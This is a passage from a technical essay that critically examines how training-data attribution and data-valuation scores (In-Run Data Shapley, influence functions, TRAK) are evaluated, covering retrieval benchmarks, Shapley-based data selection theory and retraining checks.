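For GPT-2, In-Run Data Shapley ranked the original in the top 0.05% on average even for the similar-topic queries, while word matching no longer ranked it highly. Influence functions gave ranks of 1, 1, 39.3 and 292, so most of this success was not specific to In-Run Data Shapley.

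Each average covers only three texts, so one text could account for most of it. BM25's average rank would be 20,917 if it ranked two of the originals near the top and the third at about 62,700. Something like this is plausible, because the similar-topic query for the Obama passage reuses much of the original's wording. The query opens with the morning after a landmark event and what The New York Times declared.

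Wang and colleagues conclude that a training text can contribute to an output that does not resemble it, and that the text's owner may deserve payment. This conclusion assumes that the scores are right. To test the scores with the same experiment, we would have to assume instead that the band passage helped GPT-2 predict the violinist story. The ranking therefore cannot support both the conclusion and the accuracy of the scores. GPT-4 wrote the story, and other training passages about musicians may have helped GPT-2 more. A rank also doesn't measure how large the contribution was.

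The paraphrases have a clearer right answer, but they also share words with the originals, which makes the originals easier to find by word matching. Even the distant paraphrase of the band passage keeps the names of the band, its members and their academy. This explains why BM25 gave the originals an average rank of 1.6, better than In-Run Data Shapley's 32.3.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether high-scoring texts came from the same part of the Pile as the target. In-Run Data Shapley did better than BM25 for GitHub code but much worse for legal documents.

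### Why the two paraphrase tests differ

On DistilGPT-2, the SGD scores ranked even a partly identical original at 166 out of about 1,000. A random ranking would put it at about 500, so the scores contained some information, but far less than in the GPT-2 test. The Adam formula ranked the original at 3.4. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that scores have to account for the optimizer.

That may explain the difference between the two formulas on DistilGPT-2, but it cannot fully explain why the SGD scores did so much worse there than on GPT-2. Wang and colleagues had the same mismatch between formula and optimizer, but their scores still ranked the original first.

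Ding and colleagues also used single sentences as queries, while Wang and colleagues used short paragraphs or longer texts. A longer query contains more words whose gradients can match the original's, so chance has less effect on the total. The DistilGPT-2 experiment also used much shorter training texts, with 10,000 lines averaging about 35 tokens, compared with blocks of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2.

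Ding and colleagues also banned names and long content words from the two most distant kinds of query. This made the test harder and helps explain why BM25's average rank for distant paraphrases was 169.8 instead of 1.6. But the ban didn't apply to the partly identical queries, where the SGD scores had already failed.

The influence-function results may help explain that failure. The original's average rank was between 141 and 153 for all four kinds of query, so its position hardly depended on the query. The SGD scores varied only somewhat more across queries. A raw dot product favours training texts with large gradients whatever the query is, and such texts may have filled the top places in both rankings. The Adam formula gives less weight to parameters whose gradients are always large, which could have made its scores more sensitive to the query.

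Chance may also explain why the Adam scores did better for similar topics (an average rank of 69.4) than for distant paraphrases (96.6). Every average that Ding and colleagues report is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be if each one came from only five ranks.

The right answer was also sometimes unclear. One original sentence describes a politician's supporters seizing an arsenal "once more" in 1874. The wording implies an earlier seizure, which another sentence from the same article may describe. The similar-topic query, about opposing forces temporarily taking over a military installation, would fit either sentence.

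Scoring one AdamW run with both formulas on both sets of queries would separate the effect of the formula from that of the queries.

### Invented facts

A language model may have learned a real fact from any of thousands of documents. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduced in October 2026, avoids this problem by using invented facts that appear nowhere else. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on two kinds of these facts.

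In one task, the model learns functions that each always return a single value. The functions and their values are written as new tokens, so they cannot have appeared in its earlier training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1 and 50 documents about each function, in styles such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and a set of software tests. None of the documents contains the phrase "the output of", which the test questions use.

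The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. For example, a suitcase with a red strap goes to the Birch queue, and any other suitcase goes to Cedar. The test question might ask about a valise with a new combination of properties, and the word "valise" never appears in training.

For the functions, the benchmark also has a version with distractors, which are one-line texts that copy the form of the test question but name a different function. The main experiments use 50 facts. If N documents teach a fact, the benchmark measures the share of those documents ranked in the top N. A random ranking would score 2%, or 1% with distractors.

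TRAK works from the finished model, compresses the gradients, and adjusts for overlap between training examples. On the function task, it did best with one document per fact, where its recall was about 0.9. Its recall fell below 0.1 with 50 documents per fact, and distractors reduced it to almost nothing. EK-FAC, a fast version of influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Every other gradient method stayed below 0.35, including TracIn and SOURCE, which both use checkpoints from the training run. On the sorting task, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout, because the function names and the properties in the rules link the questions to the right documents.

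Using more documents per fact also meant repeating each document less often. Each training run lasted about 1,000 steps, with 10 documents per step, so the model trained on each document 200 times with one document per fact, but only four times with 50. TRAK's fall could therefore reflect fewer repetitions of each document as well as more documents per fact.

Some details of the set-up may also have disadvantaged the checkpoint methods. TracIn used eight evenly spaced checkpoints, the first taken one eighth of the way through training. The training loss fell quickly, so much of the learning may have happened before the first checkpoint. In the backdoor experiment, where TracIn did well, the model saw each example only twice. SOURCE normally approximates how an example's effect passes through later parts of training, but the benchmark's version omits that step. Training also changed the new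 tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, but the scores ignore them. The benchmark did not test In-Run Data Shapley.

Gradient methods sometimes outperform word matching. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) reports a test with Pythia-1B in which each method had to find the training examples that express a queried fact among 5,473 candidates. BM25, which matches words, found 35% of them in its top 50, while LESS and GradSim, which compare gradients, found 50% and 49%. In another test, the methods had to find 66 toxic examples in a pool of 10,000. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.292 for BM25 and 0.659 for LESS, but only 0.152 for DataInf, another gradient method. The performance of word matching depends heavily on how many distinctive words the query shares with its source.

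Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, include a similar test in a software library for attribution. The test generates invented facts and checks whether a method can find the training texts that logically imply a query. Besides recall, it reports the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct text. For three queries with ranks of 1, 2 and 10, this is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.53. Quirke and colleagues describe the test as a proxy for when a model is too large to retrain many times. They give no results from it and instead compare methods using 400 retrained models.

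### Why the right documents ranked low

The developers of the Controlled Attribution Benchmark looked for the cause of the low recall by scoring each token separately. Only a few tokens in a document carry the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them. The standard loss makes this worse. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$. An alternative, the negative log-odds, is $-\log[p/(1-p)]$. Their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

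$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

Suppose the fine-tuned model gives the function's value a probability of 0.99 and an unimportant word in the same document a probability of 0.20. Cross-entropy multiplies the log-odds gradient by 0.01 for the value and by 0.80 for the word, so the word's weight relative to the value is 80 times what it would be with log-odds. The tokens that state a fact therefore affect the score less as the model learns the fact better.

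The developers tried two changes: using the log-odds loss for the training documents, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. They tested these on Grad-Dot, which takes the dot product of gradients in the finished model, using a version with distractors and 50 documents per fact. Averaging only the top tokens raised recall from 0.01 to 0.30, changing the loss alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods and all the settings, the two changes together added 35 to 72 percentage points. A version of TracIn that scores tokens separately became nearly perfect on the function task.

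These changes improve retrieval, but they also change what TracIn measures. The factor $1-p$ is part of the gradient used in training. When a model already predicts a token confidently, another step on that token hardly changes the prediction, so a small score is correct. With the log-odds loss, the scores no longer estimate each step's effect on the target loss. They may still be better at identifying the documents from which the model learned the fact earlier, when it was less confident.

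The developers also ran a removal test on FTRACE-TREX, a separate fact-tracing benchmark. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. When the most documents were removed, using the log-odds loss increased TRAK's drop from 8% to 40%. Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, although it had helped raise recall to 1.00 on the invented facts. A change that makes a method much better at finding the expected documents may therefore do little to help it find the ones that affect the model.

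### Stating a fact and changing a model

BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would give the same ranking if the model had trained on none of the documents or had learned nothing from them. Its high recall on the invented facts shows that a method can pass this kind of test without measuring any effect the documents had on the model.

An accurate score can also fail this test. When 50 documents teach the same function, removing one changes almost nothing, as with the two near-identical examples earlier. An accurate estimate of the leave-one-out effect would therefore give all 50 low scores, and they might rank below unrelated documents with slightly larger effects. The benchmark would count this as low recall. Part of TRAK's fall may have a similar cause, since its adjustment for overlap tends to divide credit among documents with similar gradients.

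The benchmark counts distractors as wrong answers because they name a different function, but a method that ranks some of them highly may have detected a real effect. Each distractor has the exact form of the test question and ends with the same value as the function it imitates. Training on such a line could well make the model more likely to give that value when the question appears. Adding distractors did change the models' behaviour, although it also doubled the number of training steps. With five or more documents per fact, the models answered every function question correctly without distractors, but average accuracy ranged from 78% to 99% with them.

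Removing a whole group gives a clearer result. If we removed all 50 documents about one function, nothing left in the training data would connect that function to its value, so the model could get the value right only by chance. That result would confirm that the model learned the fact from the group, but we couldn't use it to rank the 50 documents against one another.

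## Why a better model does not show that the scores are right

The engineers remove the thousand lowest-scoring emails, and the new spam filter catches more spam than one trained after removing a thousand at random. It is tempting to conclude that the scores are correct. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The model trained on data chosen by score did better than one trained on the same amount of random data.
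2. The scores therefore put useful examples above less useful ones.
3. Each score is therefore close to the example's actual contribution.

A careful experiment can establish the first step. The other two steps follow only if selecting data by accurate scores reliably yields good data and selecting it by inaccurate scores does not, and neither is true in general.

### Correct scores can choose bad data

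Earlier studies of Shapley values had given mixed results. In some, choosing the examples with the highest values clearly beat random selection, and in others it did no better. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, looked for the reason. (Two of them, Wang and Jia, also developed In-Run Data Shapley.)

Suppose someone wants to know which of two data sets, $S_1$ or $S_2$, would train the better model, and has only the exact Shapley values of the examples. A decision rule takes those values, $\phi$, and declares $S_2$ better with probability $h(\phi)$. Let $U$ be the utility function, which gives the performance of a model trained on each subset. Wang and colleagues prove that for every rule

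$$\inf_{U:\; U(S_1) \ge U(S_2)} \big[1 - h(\phi(U))\big] \;+\; \inf_{U:\; U(S_1) < U(S_2)} h(\phi(U)) \;\le\; 1.$$

The first term is the rule's lowest chance of being right when $S_1$ is at least as good, and the second is its lowest chance when $S_2$ is better. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can do better than a coin toss by this measure.

Shapley values discard most of the information about performance. Twenty examples have 1,048,575 non-empty subsets, each with its own performance, but only 20 Shapley values. Wang and colleagues consider any list of Shapley values and any two different subsets, neither of which is empty or the whole set. They show that one utility function gives those values and makes the first subset at least as good as the second, while another gives the same values and makes the second better. A rule that uses only the values must therefore give the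 same answer in both cases. Wang and colleagues prove the same result for exact leave-one-out effects.

Their example has three clients who contribute data to a shared model. The validation set contains equal amounts of material from three sources, X, Y and Z, and the model handles a source correctly only if it has trained on data from it. In the first case, each client has data from a different source. In the second, clients 1 and 2 both have data from X and Y, and client 3 has data from Z. The table gives the model's performance:

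| Clients included | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

A client's Shapley value is the average of what the client adds over the six orders in which the three could join. In the first case, every client adds 1/3 in every order. In the second, client 3 still does. Client 1 adds 2/3 in the three orders where it joins before client 2 and nothing in the other three, so its average is also 1/3, and the same is true of client 2. Every client therefore has a value of 1/3 in both cases. But clients 1 and 2 are as good a pair as clients 1 and 3 in the first case, and a much worse pair in the second.

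With a small change to the second case, selecting clients by their correct values does worse than selecting them at random. Suppose X and Y make up 70% of the validation set and Z makes up 30%. Clients 1 and 2 share the credit for X and Y, so each has a value of 0.35, and client 3 has 0.30. Selecting the two highest values picks clients 1 and 2, and a model trained on their data scores 70%. Either of the other pairs would give 100%, so a random pair would average 90%.

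The theorem covers every utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, object that real utility functions come from particular models and data sets, so the negative result need not apply to them. The objection is fair, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how often selection fails in practice. But the theorem does show that anyone who expects to choose good data by using accurate scores is relying on a further assumption about how the examples combine.

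### Overlap between examples

That assumption often fails because examples overlap. Suppose the engineers' emails include ten equally common kinds of scam, and the filter can recognize each kind after seeing one example. The engineers can keep only ten emails. Every email's exact leave-one-out effect is zero, because others of the same kind remain, and all the Shapley values are equal. Since the scores are tied under either method, choosing the ten highest amounts to choosing at random, which covers about 6.5 of the ten kinds on average, while taking one email of each kind covers all ten.

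Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, analyze this situation in general. With $r$ equally large groups of interchangeable examples in a large data set, the top $k$ scores cover an expected

$$r\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{r}\right)^{k}\right)$$

groups, while a method that takes account of what it has already chosen covers $k$ of them, or all $r$ if $k$ is larger. Real examples are never perfectly interchangeable, but Bai and Zhi found a similar gap in an experiment with ten groups and ten choices. The examples with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups, and a method that looked for new groups covered 9.7. More precise scores can even make the choice worse, if the highest ones fall within a few groups.

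Bai and Zhi recovered much of the loss without changing the scores. When the class labels matched the groups, they took the highest-scoring examples within each class instead of overall, and the resulting models did at least as well as those from methods designed to cover the groups. A poor result in a downstream test may therefore come from the selection rule rather than the scores.

Overlap also complicates the search for examples to remove. Even in linear regression, where the exact effect of removing any one point is easy to compute, the points with the largest individual effects may not form the most influential group, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. Suppose the data contains $c$ identical copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, which measures how strongly a point pulls the model's prediction towards its own label. Removing all the copies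 has $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of removing one. With three copies and a leverage of 0.3, that is 21 times, so points that seem unimportant one at a time can matter most together. Effects can also cancel, so removing two points can change a prediction less than removing one of them. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) gives a five-point example in which the most influential point isn't in the most influential set of three.

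### Wrong scores can choose good data

The opposite problem is more serious for the published evidence, which consists mostly of successes. Wang and colleagues prove a second theorem, about data sets that mix clean and bad examples. The theorem assumes that replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers performance, whatever other examples are present. If there are $k$ clean examples, the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values are then the best subset of that size.

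The first part of the proof shows that the clean examples have the highest Shapley values, and the second shows that the set of clean examples is the best subset of size $k$. The second part doesn't involve Shapley values. Any scores that rank the clean examples above the bad ones give the same subset, however wrong they are in other ways.

Suppose the engineers have six emails, the last two mislabelled, and the emails' contributions simply add up. The table gives each email's true contribution, as the number of extra spam messages the filter catches, and the score from a faulty method:

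| Email | Label | True contribution | Faulty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Correct | 6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Correct | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | Correct | 1 | 40 |
| 5 | Wrong | −2 | −300 |
| 6 | Wrong | −5 | −0.01 |

The faulty method reverses the order within each group, and its numbers are far off. The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.37. But its top four are emails 1 to 4, and using those four catches 18 extra messages, the best result possible with any number of emails. Using all six would catch 11, and using a random four would catch 7.3 on average. Of the 720 ways to rank six emails, 48 put the four clean ones first, and all 48 would get the same result in this experiment.

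Choosing only two emails would expose the problem. The faulty method would select emails 3 and 4, which help the model catch 4 extra messages. Ranking by the correct contributions would select emails 1 and 2, which help it catch 14. Testing subsets of several sizes is therefore more informative than testing one size, though it still checks only the order of the scores.

Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that real data sets behave similarly. They flipped different shares of the labels, then estimated Shapley values for logistic regression from 40,000 trained models per data set. They compared the data chosen using these values with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. With no flipped labels, the chosen data did only slightly better than the average random subset, or did worse. With many flipped labels, it came close to the best of the 50,000 or beat it. The estimation method was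 the same throughout, so the success of selection depended heavily on how much bad data there was to avoid. GREATS also gained most over random selection when the training answers were corrupt.

Very different scores can all pass the same test. In the removal experiment of *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of data valuation methods, all but one method did better than random removal. These methods define an example's value in different ways, so they can't all be correct estimates of a single quantity.

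*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) scored the WikiText-2 training data twice, once with a GPT-2 fine-tuned on that data and once with the original GPT-2. Training on the top 60% of the data by each set of scores gave comparable results. The original model's scores can be used to predict which texts will be useful, but they don't measure what each text did in a training run that had not yet started.

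### When adding up scores works

Wang and colleagues also describe a class of utility functions for which Shapley values always choose the best subset, whatever its size. They call these monotonically transformed modular functions, and they have the form

$$U(S) = f\Big(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Big).$$

Each example $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that doesn't depend on the other examples. The function $f$ turns the total weight into performance. It never decreases, but it can flatten out, as accuracy usually does when a model has plenty of data. The best subset of any size consists of the examples with the largest weights, and Shapley values also rank the examples by weight.

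The second case in the table of clients does not have this form. If it did, client 1 would have a larger weight than client 3, because client 1 alone does better than client 3 alone. Clients 1 and 2 together would then do better than clients 2 and 3 together, but they do worse.

Some simple classifiers do fit the form when there is only one validation example. A kernel classifier, for instance, adds up votes from the training examples, weighted by their similarity to the new one, so each training example has a fixed weight for or against the right answer. Accuracy over a whole validation set is harder to fit, because a training example can help with some validation examples and be irrelevant to others. Tian and colleagues found that, for this reason, the sum of a subset's Shapley values predicted its accuracy poorly. They compute separate values for each validation example and combine them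 with diminishing returns, so a subset gains little from more help on validation examples that are already classified correctly. This made selection much more effective.

First-order In-Run Data Shapley has the required form, since its approximate utility is the sum of the examples' own scores. Selecting the highest-scoring examples therefore always maximizes that utility. But as the example with two updates showed, this utility doesn't measure how well a new model trained on the subset would perform, which is what matters for selection.

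To predict whether Shapley values will choose good data, Wang and colleagues measure how nearly the real utility function has this form. They train models on many random subsets and fit a function $\tilde{U}$ of the right form to the results, with a small neural network as $f$. The fit measure is the remaining error relative to the variation in performance:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(U(S) - \tilde{U}(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(U(S)\big)}.$$

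The measure of fit is 0 when the fit is perfect and 1 when the function does no better than predicting the average performance every time. The experiments used 200 versions of each data set, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, and tested selections of 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples. Selecting by Shapley value produced better data when the fit was better. When the fit was poor, the results varied widely, because selection can still succeed for utility functions of other forms.

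The measure has limited use for training-time scores because it requires performance figures from many retrained models, and training-time methods are meant to avoid retraining. Wang and colleagues also warn that it is less reliable for comparing data from different domains. It gives a sensible explanation for the mixed results, but it predicts whether selection will work and does not show whether a particular method has estimated the Shapley values correctly.

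### Scores from one run, tested in another

Another problem is that training-time scores describe one particular run, but a pruning experiment tests them on a new run, and often on the average of several runs.

Two training runs on the same data can produce quite different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) criticizes traditional attribution methods for not properly accounting for this variation. *f-INE* (2025) finds that influence scores are also inconsistent from one random seed to another.

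Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much chance affects a model's outputs. They trained several models on each of many random subsets and compared the variance in outputs due to the seed with the variance due to the subset. The typical ratio of seed variance to subset variance was 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering data set, and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, but 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10. A score that perfectly predicted the average output for each subset would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the outputs of single runs on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.92 on QNLI and 0.85 on WikiText-2. These ratios are for outputs on individual test examples. Accuracy over a whole test set usually varies less.

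A pruning experiment can't check the part of a score that is specific to one run. In the example with two updates, A received four times as much credit as B only because it came first. That is correct for that run, but a new model trained on A alone would end up identical to one trained on B alone. If pruning by training-time scores works, the scores must contain some information that carries over to other runs, such as which documents are blank. This is little evidence that the scores are right about the run they came from.

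*MAGIC* (2025) draws the same distinction and defines a separate task, single-model data attribution, which means determining how a specific trained model would have differed if its training data had been different. Testing an answer requires keeping everything else in the training run fixed.

### Choosing data changes the run

Online selection avoids this mismatch because it uses the scores in the run that produced them. But the scores also determine which examples that run trains on. Suppose the software scores 32 candidates and trains on the 16 with the highest scores. The other 16 never enter the update, so dropping them from the run would not change the final model, whatever scores they received. If the software was wrong to reject one of them, the run provides no evidence of the mistake.

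Each selection also affects later ones, because the model scores new candidates with parameters that depend on all the earlier selections. After the first few updates, the selective run and the random run have different parameters. The performance gap between the finished models is the combined result of thousands of selections, so we can't use it to check any one score.

Online selection also does not need scores that estimate an example's effect on the finished model. Deng and colleagues found that selecting data with scores that cover only the next 2 to 10 steps worked at least as well as using scores that cover a complete run. They reasonably attribute this to the error that estimates accumulate over longer horizons. But a two-step score leaves out nearly all of an early example's later effects.

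### Targets that resemble the test

In the Pile experiment, each passage was scored by how it affected the loss on the Pile's validation set, and the new model was then judged by its loss on the test set. Using separate examples prevents the scores from simply fitting the test examples. However, the two sets still have much the same subjects and style, so a method can succeed by finding text that resembles both.

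This similarity may be superficial. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) reports that the similarity of two examples' gradients in a language model depends more on the format of the answer than on the content of the task. It also finds that LESS, a widely used gradient method for selecting data, favours examples in the same format as the target. If the target is a set of multiple-choice questions about medicine, multiple-choice questions about cooking might score higher than a medical textbook. Training on the cooking questions could well raise the test score by teaching the format, as may have happened with GREATS on MMLU.

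These scores may be right, because the cooking questions would lower the target loss, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the questions taught the model medicine. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) found that when researchers represent the data by gradients, a chosen subset's distance from the target strongly predicts how well the model performs. It also shows that several existing selection methods approximately minimize this distance. A method that selects only for closeness to the target can therefore do well without estimating any example's contribution.

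Matlin and colleagues recommend testing on task formats that the target did not include. For the medical example, this could mean asking the model to write short answers. The gain should shrink if the model had mainly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

### Better averages, wrong examples

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 emails the engineers removed had wrong labels, and the other 800 were harmless. The new filter could still be much better than one trained after removing 1,000 emails at random. But if an engineer picked one of the removed emails at random, there would be an 80% chance that it hadn't been harming the filter. The experiment showed only that the removed emails were worse than average as a group.

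Scores for single examples are also more vulnerable to chance than selections of many examples. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) finds that noise from the starting parameters and the composition of batches often dominates these scores. Much of this noise can average out when engineers remove hundreds of examples together, so a selection can be reliable even when most of the individual scores are not.

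### When a better model is the right test

The best reply to this argument is that someone choosing training data wants a better model. If using the scores to choose data produces one at an acceptable cost, it doesn't matter to that person whether the scores are accurate. A doctor can likewise prescribe a drug that works in trials without knowing how it works.

Matlin and colleagues strengthen this reply by arguing that even a perfect record of past contributions could be a poor guide to choosing data. Documents that taught a model arithmetic may be useless once it knows arithmetic, while an advanced textbook that contributed nothing early on may become valuable later. A developer needs to know how adding some data now would change the model, given what it has learned, the rest of the data and how much training remains. A selection experiment could measure this effect, which a test of past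 contributions would not capture.

Coalson and colleagues used influence functions to find the documents that made a small language model produce toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by 10% at most. Removing half of them cut it by 33%, but also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had mixed the influence of short toxic passages with that of common words and odd tokens in harmless text. When they corrected for this and suppressed individual tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level, with little loss of fluency. The document-removal results alone could not have shown whether the scores were inaccurate or whole documents were the wrong thing to remove.

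I find the reply convincing for data selection if people apply the result only to situations like the one tested. A better model doesn't show that the selection method will work with another data set or a longer run. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which filtered text gave better results at first, but unfiltered text did better once the model had repeated the smaller filtered set too many times. They also insist that a fair test must count the compute used to calculate the scores and include selection methods that use less compute.

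### Payments, audits and explanations

The faulty scores got the best possible result in the selection experiment, but payment depends on the size of each score. If the company divides a fee among the owners of the four clean emails in proportion to these scores, the owner of email 4 gets 88% of it. That owner should get less than 6% based on the email's true contribution.

Scores can also fail a selection experiment and still be suitable for payment. When X and Y made up 70% of the validation set, the two clients with the highest Shapley values were the worst pair to select. But paying clients 1 and 2 35% of a fee each and client 3 the other 30% is reasonable, since clients 1 and 2 supplied the same data and share the credit for it. Wang and colleagues suggest that In-Run Data Shapley could support royalties for the owners of training text. Their pruning results don't support this, because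 removing the worst 16% of the passages doesn't test how the method divides credit among the rest.

An audit usually concerns a particular model and source. For example, a court might ask whether a released model would have behaved differently without a company's leaked documents. Evidence that using the scores to filter out thousands of unrelated passages improved a different model has little bearing on that question. The auditors would need to know how accurate the scores are for those documents in the released model's training run.

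Explaining a behaviour requires identifying its cause. Suppose a developer wants to know why a model gives dangerous medical advice. The highest-scoring examples are posts from a health forum, and removing them makes the advice safer. The model may have learned false medical claims from the posts, or it may have learned to answer confidently in a single sentence. Removing the posts would bring the same improvement in either case, but if the confident style was the cause, car repair posts written in that style could bring the problem back.

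## Checking scores directly against retraining

Someone who uses scores to divide a fee or audit a model needs to know how closely the scores match the data's actual effects. Researchers can check this by changing the data, repeating some of the training and measuring the difference. These checks range from repeating one update to training a hundred new models, and a method can do very well in one and badly in another.

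### Repeating one update

The least demanding check is whether a score predicts the effect of a single update. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding and colleagues made one-step Adam updates for individual training examples and measured how much the target loss changed. The scores from their Adam formula had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the measured changes, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. The SGD formula, applied to the same Adam run, had a correlation of 0.843. The Adam formula's correlation stayed above 0.96 at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³.

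This is good evidence that the formula closely approximates the quantity it was derived from. But a first-order Taylor expansion becomes exact as the step shrinks, so at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ a correct derivation would almost certainly pass. The check would reveal an algebra mistake or a step too large for the expansion, but it doesn't test the effect on the finished model. In the earlier example with two updates, the credits for A and B would pass this check perfectly, even though they don't match the effects of removing either one.

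The 0.999 correlation was also measured with the full formula, not the fast version that makes the method practical. The fast version's scores correlated at 0.980 with the full formula's. If both figures come from the same examples, the fast scores must correlate at 0.97 or higher with the measured effects. In the first ten steps of training, where the terms that the fast version drops are largest, its correlation with the full formula was only 0.75 on 50 examples. Those steps may matter a lot, since data value embedding estimated that the very earliest examples had some of the largest effects on the finished model.

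Ding and colleagues give four different correlations for SGD-based values, and they come from different comparisons:

| Correlation | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 0.843 | SGD-formula scores and measured one-step effects in the same Adam run |
| About 0.74 | Not explained; it appears only in the introduction |
| About 0.11 | Apparently, scores from one run with Adam and a separate run with SGD |
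| 0.058 | Shapley values from repeated retraining with Adam and with SGD |

The abstract presents 0.11 as the correlation between SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam, but the only experiment that seems to match that figure compares two independent runs. Those runs passed through different parameters, so their scores would have differed somewhat even if both had used Adam. The relevant figure for how well the SGD formula predicts one Adam update is 0.843.

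The 0.058 correlation doesn't involve a training-time formula. It suggests that the same data can have different values under different optimizers, but Shapley values estimated from random subsets are noisy. If only a tenth of the variation in each set of estimates were real, the two sets would have a correlation of about 0.1 even if both optimizers valued the data identically. Ding and colleagues don't report a comparison between two estimates of the Adam values made with different random choices, which would show how much of the disagreement was noise.

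### Replaying the rest of the run

A stronger check measures the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect by dropping an example from one update and replaying the rest of training. Each example needs its own replay, which takes half a training run on average. Checking 200 examples therefore takes about as much compute as 100 complete runs, so researchers have done it only on a small scale.

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* checked data value embedding this way on a small network trained with SGD on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its scores had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, while those from influence functions had a very weak one. The tests that dropped an image from only one of the three passes through the data used the last pass, which made the effect easier to predict because few updates followed.

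Deng and colleagues ran the most extensive replay checks, on models trained with AdamW. For MNIST, they used a small fully connected network and a convolutional network. They replayed training without each of 200 images in turn, then compared the measured effects with the scores for each of 500 validation images. For the language models, they replayed training without each of 50 examples in turn. The table gives the average rank correlations. I calculated the number of updates from the amount of data and the batch size.

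| Model | Updates | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.948 | 0.833 |
| Convolutional network | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| | 78 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.767 | 0.523 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.672 | 0.321 |
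| | 48 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.787 | 0.383 |
| | 48 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.810 | 0.420 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 passages | 96 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| | 96 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.471 | 0.223 |
| | 96 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 64 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 64 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 64 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

For roughly bell-shaped data, a rank correlation of 0.2 means about 57% of pairs of examples are in the right order, and a correlation of 0.81 means about 81% are.

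AdamW-influence did better in every row. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST networks with SGD instead, SGD-influence did better at every learning rate. At 10⁻³, for example, SGD-influence scored 0.707 on the fully connected network and AdamW-influence scored 0.047. So the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer.

Matching the optimizer isn't enough at high learning rates, though. The best result in the table, 0.948, comes from a network that had barely begun to learn. Each Adam update moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, so 78 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ move it by less than 0.0001. At 10⁻³, a common default for Adam, AdamW-influence scored only 0.205 and 0.090. The GPT-2 results are more encouraging because the learning rates tested are ordinary for fine-tuning.

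Longer runs also make prediction harder. Doubling the number of GPT-2 passages, and with it the number of updates, cut the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ but hardly changed it at 10⁻⁵. Every later update adds some error to the estimated shift in the parameters, and larger updates add more. Few updates follow the examples from the last few steps, so AdamW-influence ranked those examples almost perfectly at every learning rate that Deng and colleagues examined in detail on MNIST.

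The Llama runs never reached the learning rates listed in the table, because their schedule raised the rate gradually over the first 100 updates and training lasted only 64. Even with these lower rates, the correlation was only 0.276 at the highest setting.

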